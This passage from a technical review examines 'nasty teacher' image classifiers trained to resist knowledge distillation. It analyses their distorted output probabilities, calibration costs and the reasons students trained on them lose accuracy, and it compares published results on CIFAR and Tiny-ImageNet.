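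In Jandial and colleagues' sequences of networks, the peaks fall on different classes from one network to the next, even though all the networks classify images accurately. This is some indirect evidence that the peaks don't reflect what an image looks like. If they did, the networks' peaks should mostly agree. But the objective trains each network to differ from the one before it, so some disagreement would appear in any case.

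### Distance from the normal teacher

Jandial and colleagues report the most direct measurements of the distortion, which are KL divergences from the normal teacher. The table also gives the divergence for an ensemble that averages the outputs of the nasty teacher and further networks trained in sequence from it.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
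| Nasty teacher | 0.44 | 14.64 | 10.49 |
| Ensemble | 0.25 | 5.84 | 5.32 |

At temperature 4, the nasty output for the bird photograph has a divergence of 0.48 from the normal output, or 0.40 with the arguments reversed. If the 0.44 is a plain divergence at temperature 4, the average CIFAR-10 output is about as distorted as the one for the bird.

The CIFAR-100 figures are about 24 and 33 times larger, but the outputs aren't necessarily that much more distorted. The temperature used to compute the figures is unknown, and they might include the training loss's τ² factor, which is 16 on CIFAR-10 and 400 on CIFAR-100. Dividing by these factors gives similar values of 0.028, 0.037 and 0.026. No single interpretation seems natural for all three numbers, so comparisons are safer within a column than across datasets.

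A nasty teacher that diverges more from its normal teacher can do slightly less damage to a student. On CIFAR-100, the nasty ResNet-18 diverges more than the nasty ResNet-50, but in the same paper a ShuffleNetV2 student reached 63.67% accuracy with the ResNet-18 and 62.80% with the ResNet-50.

Within each column, the ensemble's divergence from the normal teacher is between 44% and 60% lower than that of the nasty teacher alone. Jandial and colleagues interpret this as the ensemble recovering the class relationships that the nasty teacher hides. Part of the drop probably comes from averaging, since false peaks at different classes partly cancel out even if they are random. The paper gives only the combined figure, not the divergence of each network in the ensemble, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

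### Does only the last layer change?

A ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the ten logits as weighted sums of these features. Ma and colleagues used t-SNE to compare the features and logits of their normal and nasty networks on CIFAR-10. This method draws each image as a dot on a flat plot, keeping close neighbours close together. The two networks' features formed similar plots, but the nasty network's logits had shifted heavily. They concluded that nasty training mainly changes the weights of the last layer.

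The later papers found compatible patterns. Jandial and colleagues plotted the features of a normal ResNet-18, a nasty one, and two more networks trained in sequence from the nasty one, and found similar class separation in all four. Kundu and colleagues plotted the logits of a nasty ResNet-50 and found that the clusters of some classes had shifted and moved closer together. (Temperature plays no role in any of these plots, since features and logits come before the softmax.)

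A t-SNE plot is good evidence that images of the same class still group together and that the groups are still separate, which fits the nasty network's high accuracy. But it doesn't reliably show distances between groups, because t-SNE tries to preserve each point's nearest neighbours rather than its distance from faraway points. The layout also depends on a random starting position and on a setting for how many neighbours to consider. Yet Ma and colleagues describe their feature plots in terms of distances between classes, and so do Kundu and colleagues for the logits. Two classes that have moved closer together may well look as far apart as before, and two that haven't can look closer.

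The plots also can't show that the earlier layers are unchanged, and nasty training adjusts every layer. The plots depend only on how an image's features compare with those of other images in the same network. If training rotated all the features in the 512-dimensional space, the distances between them would stay the same, but the weights producing the features would be quite different. Ma and colleagues' conclusion makes more sense in a weaker form, in which the earlier layers learn features about as good as a normal network's and the last layer turns them into misleading scores.

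This weaker claim is plausible because the last layer can do this alone. If the average feature vectors of the ten classes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then last-layer weights exist that give each class any desired average logits, such as high scores for bird, dog and ship on bird images. Linear independence is easy to satisfy with 512 features. Ma and colleagues later misled students by editing only the logits of a trained network, which also suggests that misleading outputs don't need unusual features.

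But a small change in the features could have the same effect. If the features of every bird image moved slightly in the direction the last layer associates with dogs, the dog logit would rise while the birds still formed their own group, and a t-SNE plot might look the same.

An experiment could separate these explanations by freezing all the earlier layers of a normal ResNet-18 and training only a new last layer with the nasty objective. If the model's outputs misled students as much as a full nasty teacher's, the earlier layers would not need to change. Owners could then convert an existing CIFAR-10 model by training only 5,130 parameters (512 weights and one offset for each of ten classes) instead of the whole network. None of the three papers reports this experiment.

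### Variation within one class

A nasty teacher could give every bird image the same false peaks, for instance at dog and ship, or false peaks that vary from image to image. If the peaks were the same, the output would contain no information about an image beyond its class, and a student would learn one false association for birds in general.

Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, use a measure that bears on this question. For each class, they average the output probabilities of all its images, then compute the KL divergence of each image's output from that average and take the mean. In symbols, the spread of class y is

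the average, over images x of class y, of KL(q_x, s_y)

where q_x is the output for image x and s_y is the average output for the class. The result is zero if all the images have the same output. If half the birds had the output "half bird, half dog" and the other half had "half bird, half ship", the average would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the spread would be 0.5 · log 2, or about 0.35. Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information.

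The spread also depends on temperature. For three randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes (beaver, orchids and motorcycle), an ordinary ResNet-50 had its largest spread at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4. Ye and colleagues then proposed a defense that trains a network to keep the spread small at every temperature, and compared it on CIFAR-100 with nasty teachers and other existing defenses. The nasty teachers and the other defenses all reached a relatively high spread at some temperature. The paper plots these curves but gives no numerical value for the nasty teacher.

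So a nasty teacher's outputs differ between images of the same class and contain some information about the individual image. But the measure doesn't show whether the secondary peaks fall on different classes for different images. The spread would also increase if the teacher assigned the correct class 60% for one bird image and 90% for another, even if both had their secondary peak at dog.

Ye and colleagues also plot outputs as points in a triangle whose corners represent three classes. The plots use a "power transform" of 4, equivalent to a temperature of 0.25, which sharpens the probabilities instead of softening them. In the bird example, the ratio of bird to dog probability is about 20 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 160,000 to 1 at temperature 0.25. If the printed setting is correct, most secondary peaks would be invisible in these plots.

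### The cost to users who read the probabilities

A customer who uses only the predicted label is little affected. But many customers also read the highest probability as confidence, for example to decide which images a person should check. This works if the network is well calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures how far a network is from this. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

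Ye and colleagues measured this error for four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.42% | 77.81% |
| Nasty | 16.47% | 77.31% |
| Label smoothing | 21.48% | 78.45% |
| Their own defense | 11.24% | 78.72% |

The nasty teacher's calibration error is about 1.7 times that of the normal teacher, although its accuracy is only half a point lower. A network trained with label smoothing, which mixes the labels with a small uniform probability over all classes, had an even higher calibration error. These figures don't show whether the nasty teacher was overconfident or underconfident.

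The exact calibration numbers may not be reliable. The text presents them as results for all of CIFAR-100, but the caption contains the phrase "three projected probability clusters", which may mean that they cover only three classes. Ye and colleagues also report that the normal ResNet-50's outputs on the test set have an average entropy of 0.064. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability across classes, and a value this low implies an average confidence of at least 95%. Since the network's accuracy is 77.81%, its calibration error over the whole test set would have to be at least 17%, not the reported 9.42%. At least one of the entropy and calibration figures must be wrong, or the two must cover different images.

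Their nasty teacher may also differ somewhat from the original, because they used a weight of 0.01 on the divergence term, twice the value Ma and colleagues used on CIFAR-100, and they write the loss with the normal teacher's output first and without a temperature. The measurement is still the only direct evidence on calibration in these papers, and it matches what one would expect, since secondary peaks take probability from the right class.

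The shape of the outputs suggests other drawbacks for honest users, though these papers do not measure them. A customer who accepts only predictions above 95% confidence would accept the normal teacher's prediction of bird, at 0.999, but reject the nasty teacher's, at 0.926, although both are right. A customer who looks at the second most likely class, perhaps to offer a choice of answers, would get dog from the nasty teacher instead of airplane.

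The usual fix for an overconfident network is to choose a single temperature on held-out images, typically above 1, and apply it to all outputs. With a nasty teacher, this could make the outputs more misleading by raising the probabilities of the false classes. At temperature 2, the normal teacher still gives the bird 0.94, while the nasty teacher gives it 0.71, with 0.16 for dog and 0.12 for ship.

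An owner could avoid these drawbacks by returning only the label, which would also leave a student no wrong-class probabilities to copy. But Jandial and colleagues point out that many applications need the scores of all classes. The nasty teacher is meant for these applications, whose users are the most likely to notice that the probabilities are distorted.

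## How imitating these outputs harms a student

A nasty teacher still gives the right class its highest probability for most images, so a student that learned this ranking would be about as accurate as its teacher. Yet in the main 2021 experiments, every student of a nasty teacher was less accurate than its baseline, and some were close to random guessing. Ma and colleagues wrote in a 2022 workshop paper that it is unclear why the distorted outputs are catastrophic when they still contain the correct labels. The student also trains on the true labels, which should correct false peaks but hardly do, and the gradient of its loss shows why.

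### The student's gradient

For one image, let p_i be the teacher's probability for class i at temperature τ_s and q_i the student's probability at the same temperature. Let s_i be the student's probability at temperature 1, and let y_i be 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. The slope of the student's loss with respect to its logit for class i is

α · τ_s · (q_i − p_i) + (1 − α) · (s_i − y_i)

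The first term is the slope of the KL divergence, (q_i − p_i)/τ_s, multiplied by the loss's factor α·τ_s². The second term comes from the cross-entropy. The push on a logit is the slope with its sign reversed, so imitation raises a logit whenever the teacher's softened probability for that class is higher than the student's, while the label raises only the correct class's logit.

In the cat photograph example, the nasty logits are 8 for cat, −8 for dog, −8 for bird and 5 for truck. An untrained student gives each of the four classes a probability of 0.25 at any temperature. With α = 0.9 and τ_s = 4, the pushes on its logits are as follows.

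| Class | Nasty teacher, τ = 4 | Push from imitation | Push from the label | Total | Total with the normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.663 | +1.486 | +0.075 | +1.561 | +1.322 |
| Dog | 0.012 | −0.856 | −0.025 | −0.881 | −0.135 |
| Bird | 0.012 | −0.856 | −0.025 | −0.881 | −0.552 |
| Truck | 0.313 | +0.227 | −0.025 | +0.202 | −0.635 |

Imitation pushes the truck logit up about nine times as hard as the label pushes it down. A normal teacher would push the truck logit down harder than that of any other class. But the nasty teacher also pushes the cat logit up, slightly harder than the normal teacher does, so after this one step the student would correctly answer "cat". The gradient explains why the student learns the false peak, but not yet why it would give any wrong answers.

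### Why the imbalance levels off

The factor α·τ_s suggests that imitation at temperature 20 should outweigh the label five times as much as at temperature 4, and that this would continue at higher temperatures. It does not, because a higher temperature also moves both networks' softened probabilities closer to even, so the difference between them shrinks. For the same untrained student and the same nasty output, the pushes from imitation are:

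| τ_s | Cat | Truck | Truck push relative to the label's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.63 | −0.18 | same direction |
| 4 | +1.49 | +0.23 | 9 times |
| 20 | +2.02 | +1.11 | 45 times |
| 100 | +1.99 | +1.27 | 51 times |

The push on truck grows about fivefold between temperatures 4 and 20, but only 14% between 20 and 100. In the high-temperature approximation by Hinton and colleagues, the loss's τ_s² factor cancels the temperature, which leaves a push of α·(v_i − z_i)/N for teacher logit v_i and student logit z_i. The truck logit is 5.75 above the teacher's average, so the limit for truck is 0.9 × 5.75 / 4, or 1.29.

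### An exact copy would be harmless

If the student has learned the nasty logits for this photograph exactly, the imitation push is zero, but the label still pushes the cat logit up and the truck logit down by about 0.005 each. At τ_s = 4, this can widen the gap between cat and truck from 3 to only about 3.02 before imitation balances it. So the labels can't remove the false peak, but the student answers "cat", as its teacher does.

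A student that matched the teacher's outputs on every image would have the teacher's accuracy. The harm must therefore come from imperfect copying, which is normal. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a surprisingly large gap often remains between the outputs of teacher and student, even when the student is large enough to match the teacher perfectly.

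A student's copying errors do more harm when it learns from a nasty teacher. In the bird example, the normal teacher's logit for bird was 7 above the next highest, airplane, while the nasty teacher's was only 3 above dog. A student that underestimates these gaps by 4 would still answer "bird" after learning from the normal teacher, but would answer "dog" after learning from the nasty one.

The labels seem to contribute almost nothing. Jandial and colleagues distilled two students from nasty teachers without labels, and both scored slightly higher than with them. The plain CNN reached 82.64% on CIFAR-10, against 82.27% with labels, and ShuffleNetV2 reached 64.41% on CIFAR-100, against 63.67%. Differences this small could be chance.

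This account does not explain which property of the outputs harms a student that copies them. Published explanations differ on whether the harm comes from false information about incorrect classes or from a lack of information about most of them.

### False similarity

In the 2021 paper, Ma and colleagues say that the peaks give the student "a false sense of generalization". A student uses the same learned features for all classes, so if the teacher's outputs associate cats with trucks, features that detect cats will also raise the truck logit. The cat logit stays higher on a typical cat photograph, but the inflated truck logit can exceed it on an unusual one, where the cat features respond weakly. The student would also lose the true association between cats and dogs, which might have helped it recognise animals in general.

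The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it separately. Losing the true similarities may not do much damage on its own. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* argues that soft targets help a student mainly by regularising it, which keeps it from becoming too confident in its training labels. It conjectures that a teacher with unreliable or even no similarity information may still improve a student. If so, a teacher whose wrong-class probabilities contained no useful information should be roughly harmless, and a nasty teacher's outputs would have to do more than lack similarity information to harm a student.

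Li, Fan and colleagues split the benefit of distillation into three parts: correct guidance, smooth regularisation, and distinct probabilities for the incorrect classes. In these terms, a nasty teacher keeps most of the correct guidance. Its probabilities for the incorrect classes are very distinct, but the classes that stand out may be the wrong ones, and its outputs may be too uneven to regularise the student.

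### Wrong peaks that compete with the right class

Jandial and colleagues attribute the harm more to the height of the false peaks. They argue that the student learns the high-scoring wrong classes as if they were as important as the right one and ignores the low-scoring classes, and that this false signal makes training diverge. On this account, it matters more whether the dog probability is nearly as high as the bird probability than whether dogs look like birds.

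They tested whether more false peaks do more harm, as this idea implies. The later networks in their sequences appeared to have more peaks, and students trained on them did worse. On CIFAR-10, a ShuffleNetV2 student reached 79.73% accuracy with an ordinary nasty teacher and 73.23% with one of these later networks. The later network was less accurate, at 92.99%, so they also stopped the training of a nasty teacher early, at 93.02%. Its ShuffleNetV2 student reached 87.81%, so the extra harm did not come from the teacher's lower accuracy. But they did not count the peaks, and a later network may differ from a nasty teacher in other ways, such as which classes have the peaks.

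### Sparse outputs

The 2022 poster by Ma and colleagues instead attributes the harm to the sparsity of the outputs. If the teacher gives probability only to a small set M of classes and exactly zero to the rest, the rest add nothing to the KL divergence, and the student learns very firmly that the answer is in M. A hard label would identify the correct class in M, but the softened output gives the classes in M almost equal probabilities. The poster concludes that the student can't tell them apart and "undoubtedly" gives a wrong prediction.

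"Undoubtedly" is too strong, since the output still ranks the classes in M and an exact copy would still be accurate. But the four-class example shows how large the effect can be, even with a normal teacher and a true similarity. Suppose an owner keeps only the normal logits for cat and dog, 8 and 4, and removes the two unlikely classes, bird and truck. At temperature 20, the output is 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, which turns a mild hint that cats resemble dogs into a near tie. Imitating this output gives an untrained student's dog logit an upward push of 3.60, about thirty times the 0.11 it would get from the full normal output.

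Ma and colleagues' Stingy Teacher keeps the highest few logits of an ordinary trained network and sets all the others to minus infinity, so it has no false similarities. If it harms students, false similarity is not necessary for harm.

To test the explanation, they also compared three kinds of teacher output on CIFAR-100, called "stingy-sparse", "stingy-smooth" and "reversed" logits. Judging by their names, the first keeps only the top classes, the second also spreads some probability evenly over the remaining classes, and the third reverses the order of the wrong classes. The reversed logits are the most informative case because they would contain false similarity without sparsity. *Adversarial Sparse Teacher* (Yilmaz and Keles, 2024) summarises the conclusion of this work as follows: smooth outputs improve a student, and sparse ones make the teacher resistant to distillation. That summary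 does not cover the reversed logits, so it supports sparsity as a cause of harm without ruling out false similarity.

Work on other tasks also suggests that the small probabilities matter. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping only the top few probabilities of a language model gives the student a biased picture of the teacher, which makes the student worse. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) tests very small networks on recovering memorised examples missing from the student's training data. Setting even one of the smallest probabilities to zero did serious damage, and accuracy fell quickly as the researchers removed more. Neither study involves image classifiers that learn from false peaks.

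### Comparing false and missing similarity

The most useful evidence comes from the experiments by Yilmaz and Keles, who compared several kinds of misleading teacher on CIFAR-100 in one setup:

- the normal ResNet-18
- a nasty ResNet-18
- the Stingy Teacher, which keeps a fifth of the normal network's logits, or 20 classes
- a "trained sparse" teacher, a network that learns to produce the normal network's sparse outputs by itself
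- their own defense, which learns sparse outputs that the normal network gives for adversarial images (images with small changes that make a network misclassify them)

They also measured the entropy of the softened outputs for two of the classes. The normal teacher's values are just under 2, so the logarithms must be base 10, which gives an even spread over 100 classes an entropy of 2. For each entropy H, the table lists 10^H, the number of classes that would give the same entropy if the output were spread evenly over them. The last two columns give the change in the student's accuracy from its baseline, in percentage points.

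| Teacher | Equivalent number of classes | ShuffleNetV2 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 and 100 | +2.28 | +0.84 |
| Trained sparse | 1.7 and 4.7 | −3.63 | −0.86 |
| Nasty | 1.8 and 5.1 | −7.09 | −3.60 |
| Stingy | not measured | −21.61 | −22.98 |
| Adversarial sparse | 60 and 36 | −28.85 | −12.38 |

The Stingy Teacher harms ShuffleNetV2 three times as much as the nasty teacher does, although its output contains only true similarities. So an output that leaves out classes can severely damage a student even if it has no false peaks.

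The nasty teacher and the trained sparse teacher concentrate their outputs about equally, on two to five classes, but the nasty teacher harms ShuffleNetV2 about twice as much and ResNet-18 four times as much. One plausible reason is that the trained sparse teacher learned its peaks from a normal network, so they probably fall on classes that look alike, while the nasty teacher's peaks may not.

The adversarial sparse teacher is hard to reconcile with sparsity as the only cause. Its outputs are spread over the equivalent of 36 to 60 classes, with about six to eight peaks on top, and it harms ShuffleNetV2 more than any other teacher in the table. Yet sparsity played some role in its training. When Yilmaz and Keles trained the same kind of teacher without making its targets sparse, the student reached 79.69%, above its baseline of 78.28%. (The teacher itself was 1.67 points less accurate than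 normal, which is too little to explain a drop of 28.85.)

These results suggest that missing classes and false peaks harm a student in separate ways. A nasty teacher probably harms students in both ways to some extent. The order of harm is the same for ResNet-50 teachers with a ShuffleNetV2 student, but the entropies cover only two classes and one teacher architecture.

Yilmaz and Keles also measured how much a teacher's outputs vary within a class. For the nasty teacher, the average KL divergence between the outputs for a reference image and for other images of the same class was 0.49 for one class and 1.07 for the other, against about 0.001 for a normal teacher. This variation could make copying harder, because the student has to learn a different pattern for each image, but it does not seem to be essential. Yilmaz and Keles's own teacher did more damage even though its outputs varied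 less than the nasty teacher's for both classes.

### Why MobileNetV2 collapses

On CIFAR-100, distillation from the nasty teachers of Ma and colleagues lowers MobileNetV2's accuracy from 69.12% to between 1.55% and 3.45%, close to the 1% expected from random guessing. ShuffleNetV2, another light network, loses between 6.68 and 12.18 points with the same teachers. Ma and colleagues explain that light networks "rely more on the guidance from teachers", so bad guidance harms them more.

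Some of the evidence supports the idea that weaker students depend more on their teacher and so are harmed more by a nasty one. With a normal ResNet-18 as the teacher, MobileNetV2 gained 3.99 points and ShuffleNetV2 3.07, while the stronger ResNet-18 student gained only 1.59. On CIFAR-10, a nasty teacher reduced ResNetC-32's accuracy by 3.35 points and the smaller ResNetC-20's by 4.27. But with a normal ResNeXt-29 teacher, all three CIFAR-100 students gained between 3.31 and 3.40 points, so MobileNetV2 depended on that teacher no more than the others did. MobileNetV2's baseline on CIFAR-100 is also only about two points below ShuffleNetV2's, so weakness alone seems unlikely to explain why MobileNetV2 lost 66 points and ShuffleNetV2 lost 7.

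The plain CNN is a better counterexample. It is the weakest student that Jandial and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy barely changed, from 58.38% at baseline to 58.62% with a nasty ResNet-18 teacher. However, they distilled the plain CNN at temperature 4 and the light networks at 20, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of temperature.

Temperature may well be the more important factor. On CIFAR-10, Kundu and colleagues distilled MobileNetV2 from a nasty ResNet-18 at temperature 4 and got 88.13% accuracy, two points below the student's baseline. Jandial and colleagues used the same architectures at temperature 20 and got 31.73%, a loss of 58 points. The two papers also used different learning rates, 0.05 and 0.1, so this isn't a clean test of temperature either.

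Imitation may harm the student by pushing its logits too hard, which would fit these results. The entropies from Yilmaz and Keles suggest that nasty outputs on CIFAR-100 stay concentrated on a few classes even after softening. (They do not give the temperature, but a normal output with its right-class logit 15 above all the others would match their entropy of 1.998 at temperature 20.) If five classes shared the teacher's probability equally at temperature 20, an untrained student would get an upward push of about 3.4 on each of those five logits, four of which are wrong. The normal output above would push the right logit up by 0.2 and leave the others almost unchanged. Training with pushes 17 times larger, at a learning rate chosen for ordinary training, could easily become unstable, and some network designs may tolerate this better than others.

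Ma and colleagues say that students may diverge during training, which would be consistent with the collapse. But Kundu and colleagues started at half the usual learning rate, and their MobileNetV2 still reached only 7.13% on CIFAR-100, with less than a point of variation between two random seeds. A direct test of divergence would be to distil MobileNetV2 with a much lower learning rate, or with a limit on the size of each update, and see whether the collapse disappears. Another test would be to shrink a single architecture step by step at a fixed temperature, to separate the effect of size from that of design. These experiments include neither test.

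Other explanations for why small students struggle come mostly from work on normal teachers. *A Good Teacher Adapts Their Knowledge for Distillation* (Qian, 2025) adjusts a large teacher's outputs to suit what a small student can represent, which improves the students. For language models, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) call the gap between teacher and student the most fundamental of several causes of failed distillation. On this view, a nasty teacher would harm small students most because its outputs are especially hard for them to reproduce, whether or not small students rely more on teachers in general.

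### Where in the student the harm arises

Kundu and colleagues changed which part of the student imitates the teacher. They attached an extra classifier after one of the four blocks of layers in a ResNet-18 student. This classifier learned from the nasty teacher, while the final classifier learned only from the labels. When a nasty ResNet-50 taught the final classifier, as usual, the student reached 72.47% accuracy on CIFAR-100. When the teacher instead taught an extra classifier after the first block, the student reached 77.19%, close to its baseline of 77.55%.

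When the extra classifier is placed after the first block, imitation directly changes only that block and the layers before it. The result therefore suggests that the main damage is in the later layers and the final classifier, where the student combines features into class scores. It doesn't show whether false similarities or missing classes cause the damage. The extra classifier also reduces the influence of a normal teacher, so a student protected this way loses much of the benefit of ordinary distillation.

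### Students of students

A student that learned from a nasty teacher can also harm the students it teaches. Kundu and colleagues had a ResNet-18 learn from a nasty ResNet-50, then used it to teach a second ResNet-18. They repeated the experiment with a normal ResNet-50 in place of the nasty one. They ran these experiments on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18 has a baseline accuracy of 77.55%.

| Original teacher | Its accuracy | First student | Second student |
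|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty ResNet-50 | 76.57% | 72.47% (−5.08) | 70.99% (−6.56) |
| Normal ResNet-50 | 78.04% | 79.39% (+1.84) | 79.47% (+1.92) |

The second student was never trained on the nasty teacher's outputs, yet it scored 6.56 points below its baseline. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the first student had itself become a nasty teacher, so someone who copies a nasty model can't clean the copy by distilling it again. The first student lost 5.08 points, and the second lost a further 1.48. That further loss is smaller, but it is still well above the 0.27-point variation they report elsewhere for the same pair of architectures.

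Their conclusion is consistent with students learning the misleading pattern, not just failing to learn the right one. But the first student could be a bad teacher simply because its accuracy is 72.47%, five points below that of a ResNet-18 trained on labels. One could test this by stopping an ordinary ResNet-18's training at 72.47% and using it as the teacher. If its student did better than 70.99%, the misleading outputs would be the more likely cause. Jandial and colleagues point to earlier work in which distillation succeeded even with poorly trained teachers, which makes low accuracy alone a less convincing explanation.

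## Harm across architectures and datasets

In the main experiments by Ma and colleagues, students of nasty teachers score 1.72 to 67.57 percentage points below their baselines, depending on the student, the teacher and the dataset. The loss can also be measured against the same student's accuracy after distillation from a normal teacher, which is what the copier would have got from an undefended model. A normal teacher raised every student in these experiments above its baseline, so this second loss is always larger. Ma and colleagues give one accuracy per case and no spread between runs, so small differences may be chance.

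### The 2021 results

On CIFAR-10 the teacher is always a ResNet-18. All accuracies are percentages, and the losses are in points.

| Student | Baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Loss against baseline | Loss against normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 | 4.18 | 5.29 |
| ResNetC-20 | 92.28 | 92.49 | 88.01 | 4.27 | 4.48 |
| ResNetC-32 | 93.04 | 93.31 | 89.69 | 3.35 | 3.62 |
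| ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 | 1.72 | 1.98 |

ResNet-18, the strongest student, loses the least accuracy, which fits Ma and colleagues' view that weak students are harmed more. But it also had the fewest errors to begin with. On the 10,000 test images, its errors rise from 487 to 659, or 35%, while the plain CNN's rise from 1,336 to 1,754, or 31%. Measured by percentage increase in errors, the plain CNN is harmed least and ResNetC-20 most, with 55% more errors.

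The differences between students are much larger on CIFAR-100.

| Student | Teacher | Baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Loss against baseline | Loss against normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 | 6.68 | 9.75 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-50 | 71.17 | 74.00 | 63.16 | 8.01 | 10.84 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNeXt-29 | 71.17 | 74.50 | 58.99 | 12.18 | 15.51 |
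| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 | 65.67 | 69.66 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | 69.12 | 72.81 | 3.36 | 65.76 | 69.45 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNeXt-29 | 69.12 | 72.43 | 1.55 | 67.57 | 70.88 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03 | 74.81 | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 77.44 | 79.65 | 71.94 | 5.50 | 7.71 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-29 | 77.44 | 80.84 | 68.52 | 8.92 | 12.32 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 80.02 | 75.03 | 3.09 | 4.99 |
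| ResNeXt-29 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 83.53 | 75.08 | 6.77 | 8.45 |

The three students that learned from every teacher lose more accuracy when the teacher is more accurate. ResNet-18 loses more than three times as much accuracy when it learns from the nasty ResNeXt-29 as when it learns from the nasty ResNet-18. With the ResNeXt-29 teacher it reaches 68.52%, slightly below what the much lighter MobileNetV2 reaches from labels alone. So even a fairly strong student can lose a lot of accuracy, and its size alone is a poor guide to how much.

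Tiny-ImageNet breaks the pattern for the teachers.

| Student | Teacher | Baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Loss against baseline | Loss against normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 55.74 | 58.09 | 23.16 | 32.58 | 34.93 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-50 | 55.74 | 58.01 | 41.84 | 13.90 | 16.17 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ResNeXt-29 | 55.74 | 57.87 | 42.73 | 13.01 | 15.14 |
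| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 51.72 | 55.99 | 1.82 | 49.90 | 54.17 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | 51.72 | 54.18 | 1.41 | 50.31 | 52.77 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNeXt-29 | 51.72 | 54.34 | 1.09 | 50.63 | 53.25 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 61.45 | 44.73 | 14.00 | 16.72 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 58.73 | 62.01 | 48.24 | 10.49 | 13.77 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-29 | 58.73 | 62.38 | 54.53 | 4.20 | 7.85 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 62.01 | 63.91 | 51.27 | 10.74 | 12.64 |
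| ResNeXt-29 | ResNeXt-29 | 62.81 | 64.22 | 59.54 | 3.27 | 4.68 |

On this dataset, the weakest teacher does the most harm to ShuffleNetV2 and ResNet-18, and the strongest does the least. Ma and colleagues do not comment on this reversal. It makes for a poor trade-off for the owner of a ResNeXt-29, which lost 2.60 points of its own accuracy, the most of any teacher, but harmed most of its students the least. MobileNetV2 collapses with all three teachers, to between 1.09% and 1.82%, where random guessing would give 0.5%.

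Nasty teachers do not always do more damage on harder datasets. A ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-18 loses 1.72 points on CIFAR-10, 2.63 on CIFAR-100 and 14.00 on Tiny-ImageNet. With a nasty ResNeXt-29 teacher, the same student loses 8.92 points on CIFAR-100 but only 4.20 on Tiny-ImageNet. The training settings also differ between datasets, since the factor on the divergence term, ω·τ_A², is twice as large on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-100. Separating the effect of the data from that of the settings would require a run with the same factor on both datasets.

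### Students as large as the teacher, or larger

Students also lose accuracy on all three datasets when they have the same architecture as their nasty teacher. They lose between 1.72 and 14.00 points, whereas the same students gain between 0.26 and 2.72 points with a normal teacher.

A model's owner cannot know what network someone will use to copy it, and that network may be larger than the teacher. Ma and colleagues therefore also used a ResNet-18 as the teacher for two larger networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

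| Dataset | Student | Baseline | Normal ResNet-18 | Nasty ResNet-18 | Loss against baseline | Loss against normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.98 | 94.45 | 93.13 | 1.85 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt-29 | 95.60 | 95.92 | 92.20 | 3.40 | 3.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 79.94 | 74.28 | 3.84 | 5.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 82.14 | 78.88 | 2.97 | 3.26 |

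All four students lose accuracy with the nasty teacher. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the normal teacher also lowered the student's accuracy by 0.53 points, so the nasty training accounts for only 1.32 points of the 1.85-point drop. ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100 finishes at 78.88%, well below its baseline but above its nasty teacher's 77.42%.

These larger students all lose more than a ResNet-18 student of the same teacher, which loses 1.72 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.63 on CIFAR-100. This doesn't fit the idea that harm simply falls as the student gets stronger. A better predictor may be whether the student shares the teacher's architecture. Ma and colleagues trained seven nasty teachers for these comparisons, counting each dataset separately, and the student with the teacher's architecture lost the least for six of them. The exception is the nasty ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the matching student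 lost 10.74 points and ResNet-18 lost 10.49. The matching student also comes out best for all five nasty teachers that Kundu and colleagues trained and all three that Yilmaz and Keles trained, although in one of these cases the margin is only 0.08 points.

This would make sense if the harm comes from imperfect copying, because a network of the same design can probably reproduce its teacher's outputs more closely. None of the three papers measures how closely each student matched its teacher, so this explanation is a guess.

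### Independent repetitions

Three other groups trained their own nasty teachers for some of the same pairs. The next table gives each student's loss relative to the baseline in the same paper, because the baselines differ between papers.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Ma and colleagues | Kundu and colleagues | Jandial and colleagues | Yilmaz and Keles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Plain CNN | 4.18 | – | 4.04 | 3.66 |
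| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNetC-20 | 4.27 | – | – | 3.83 |
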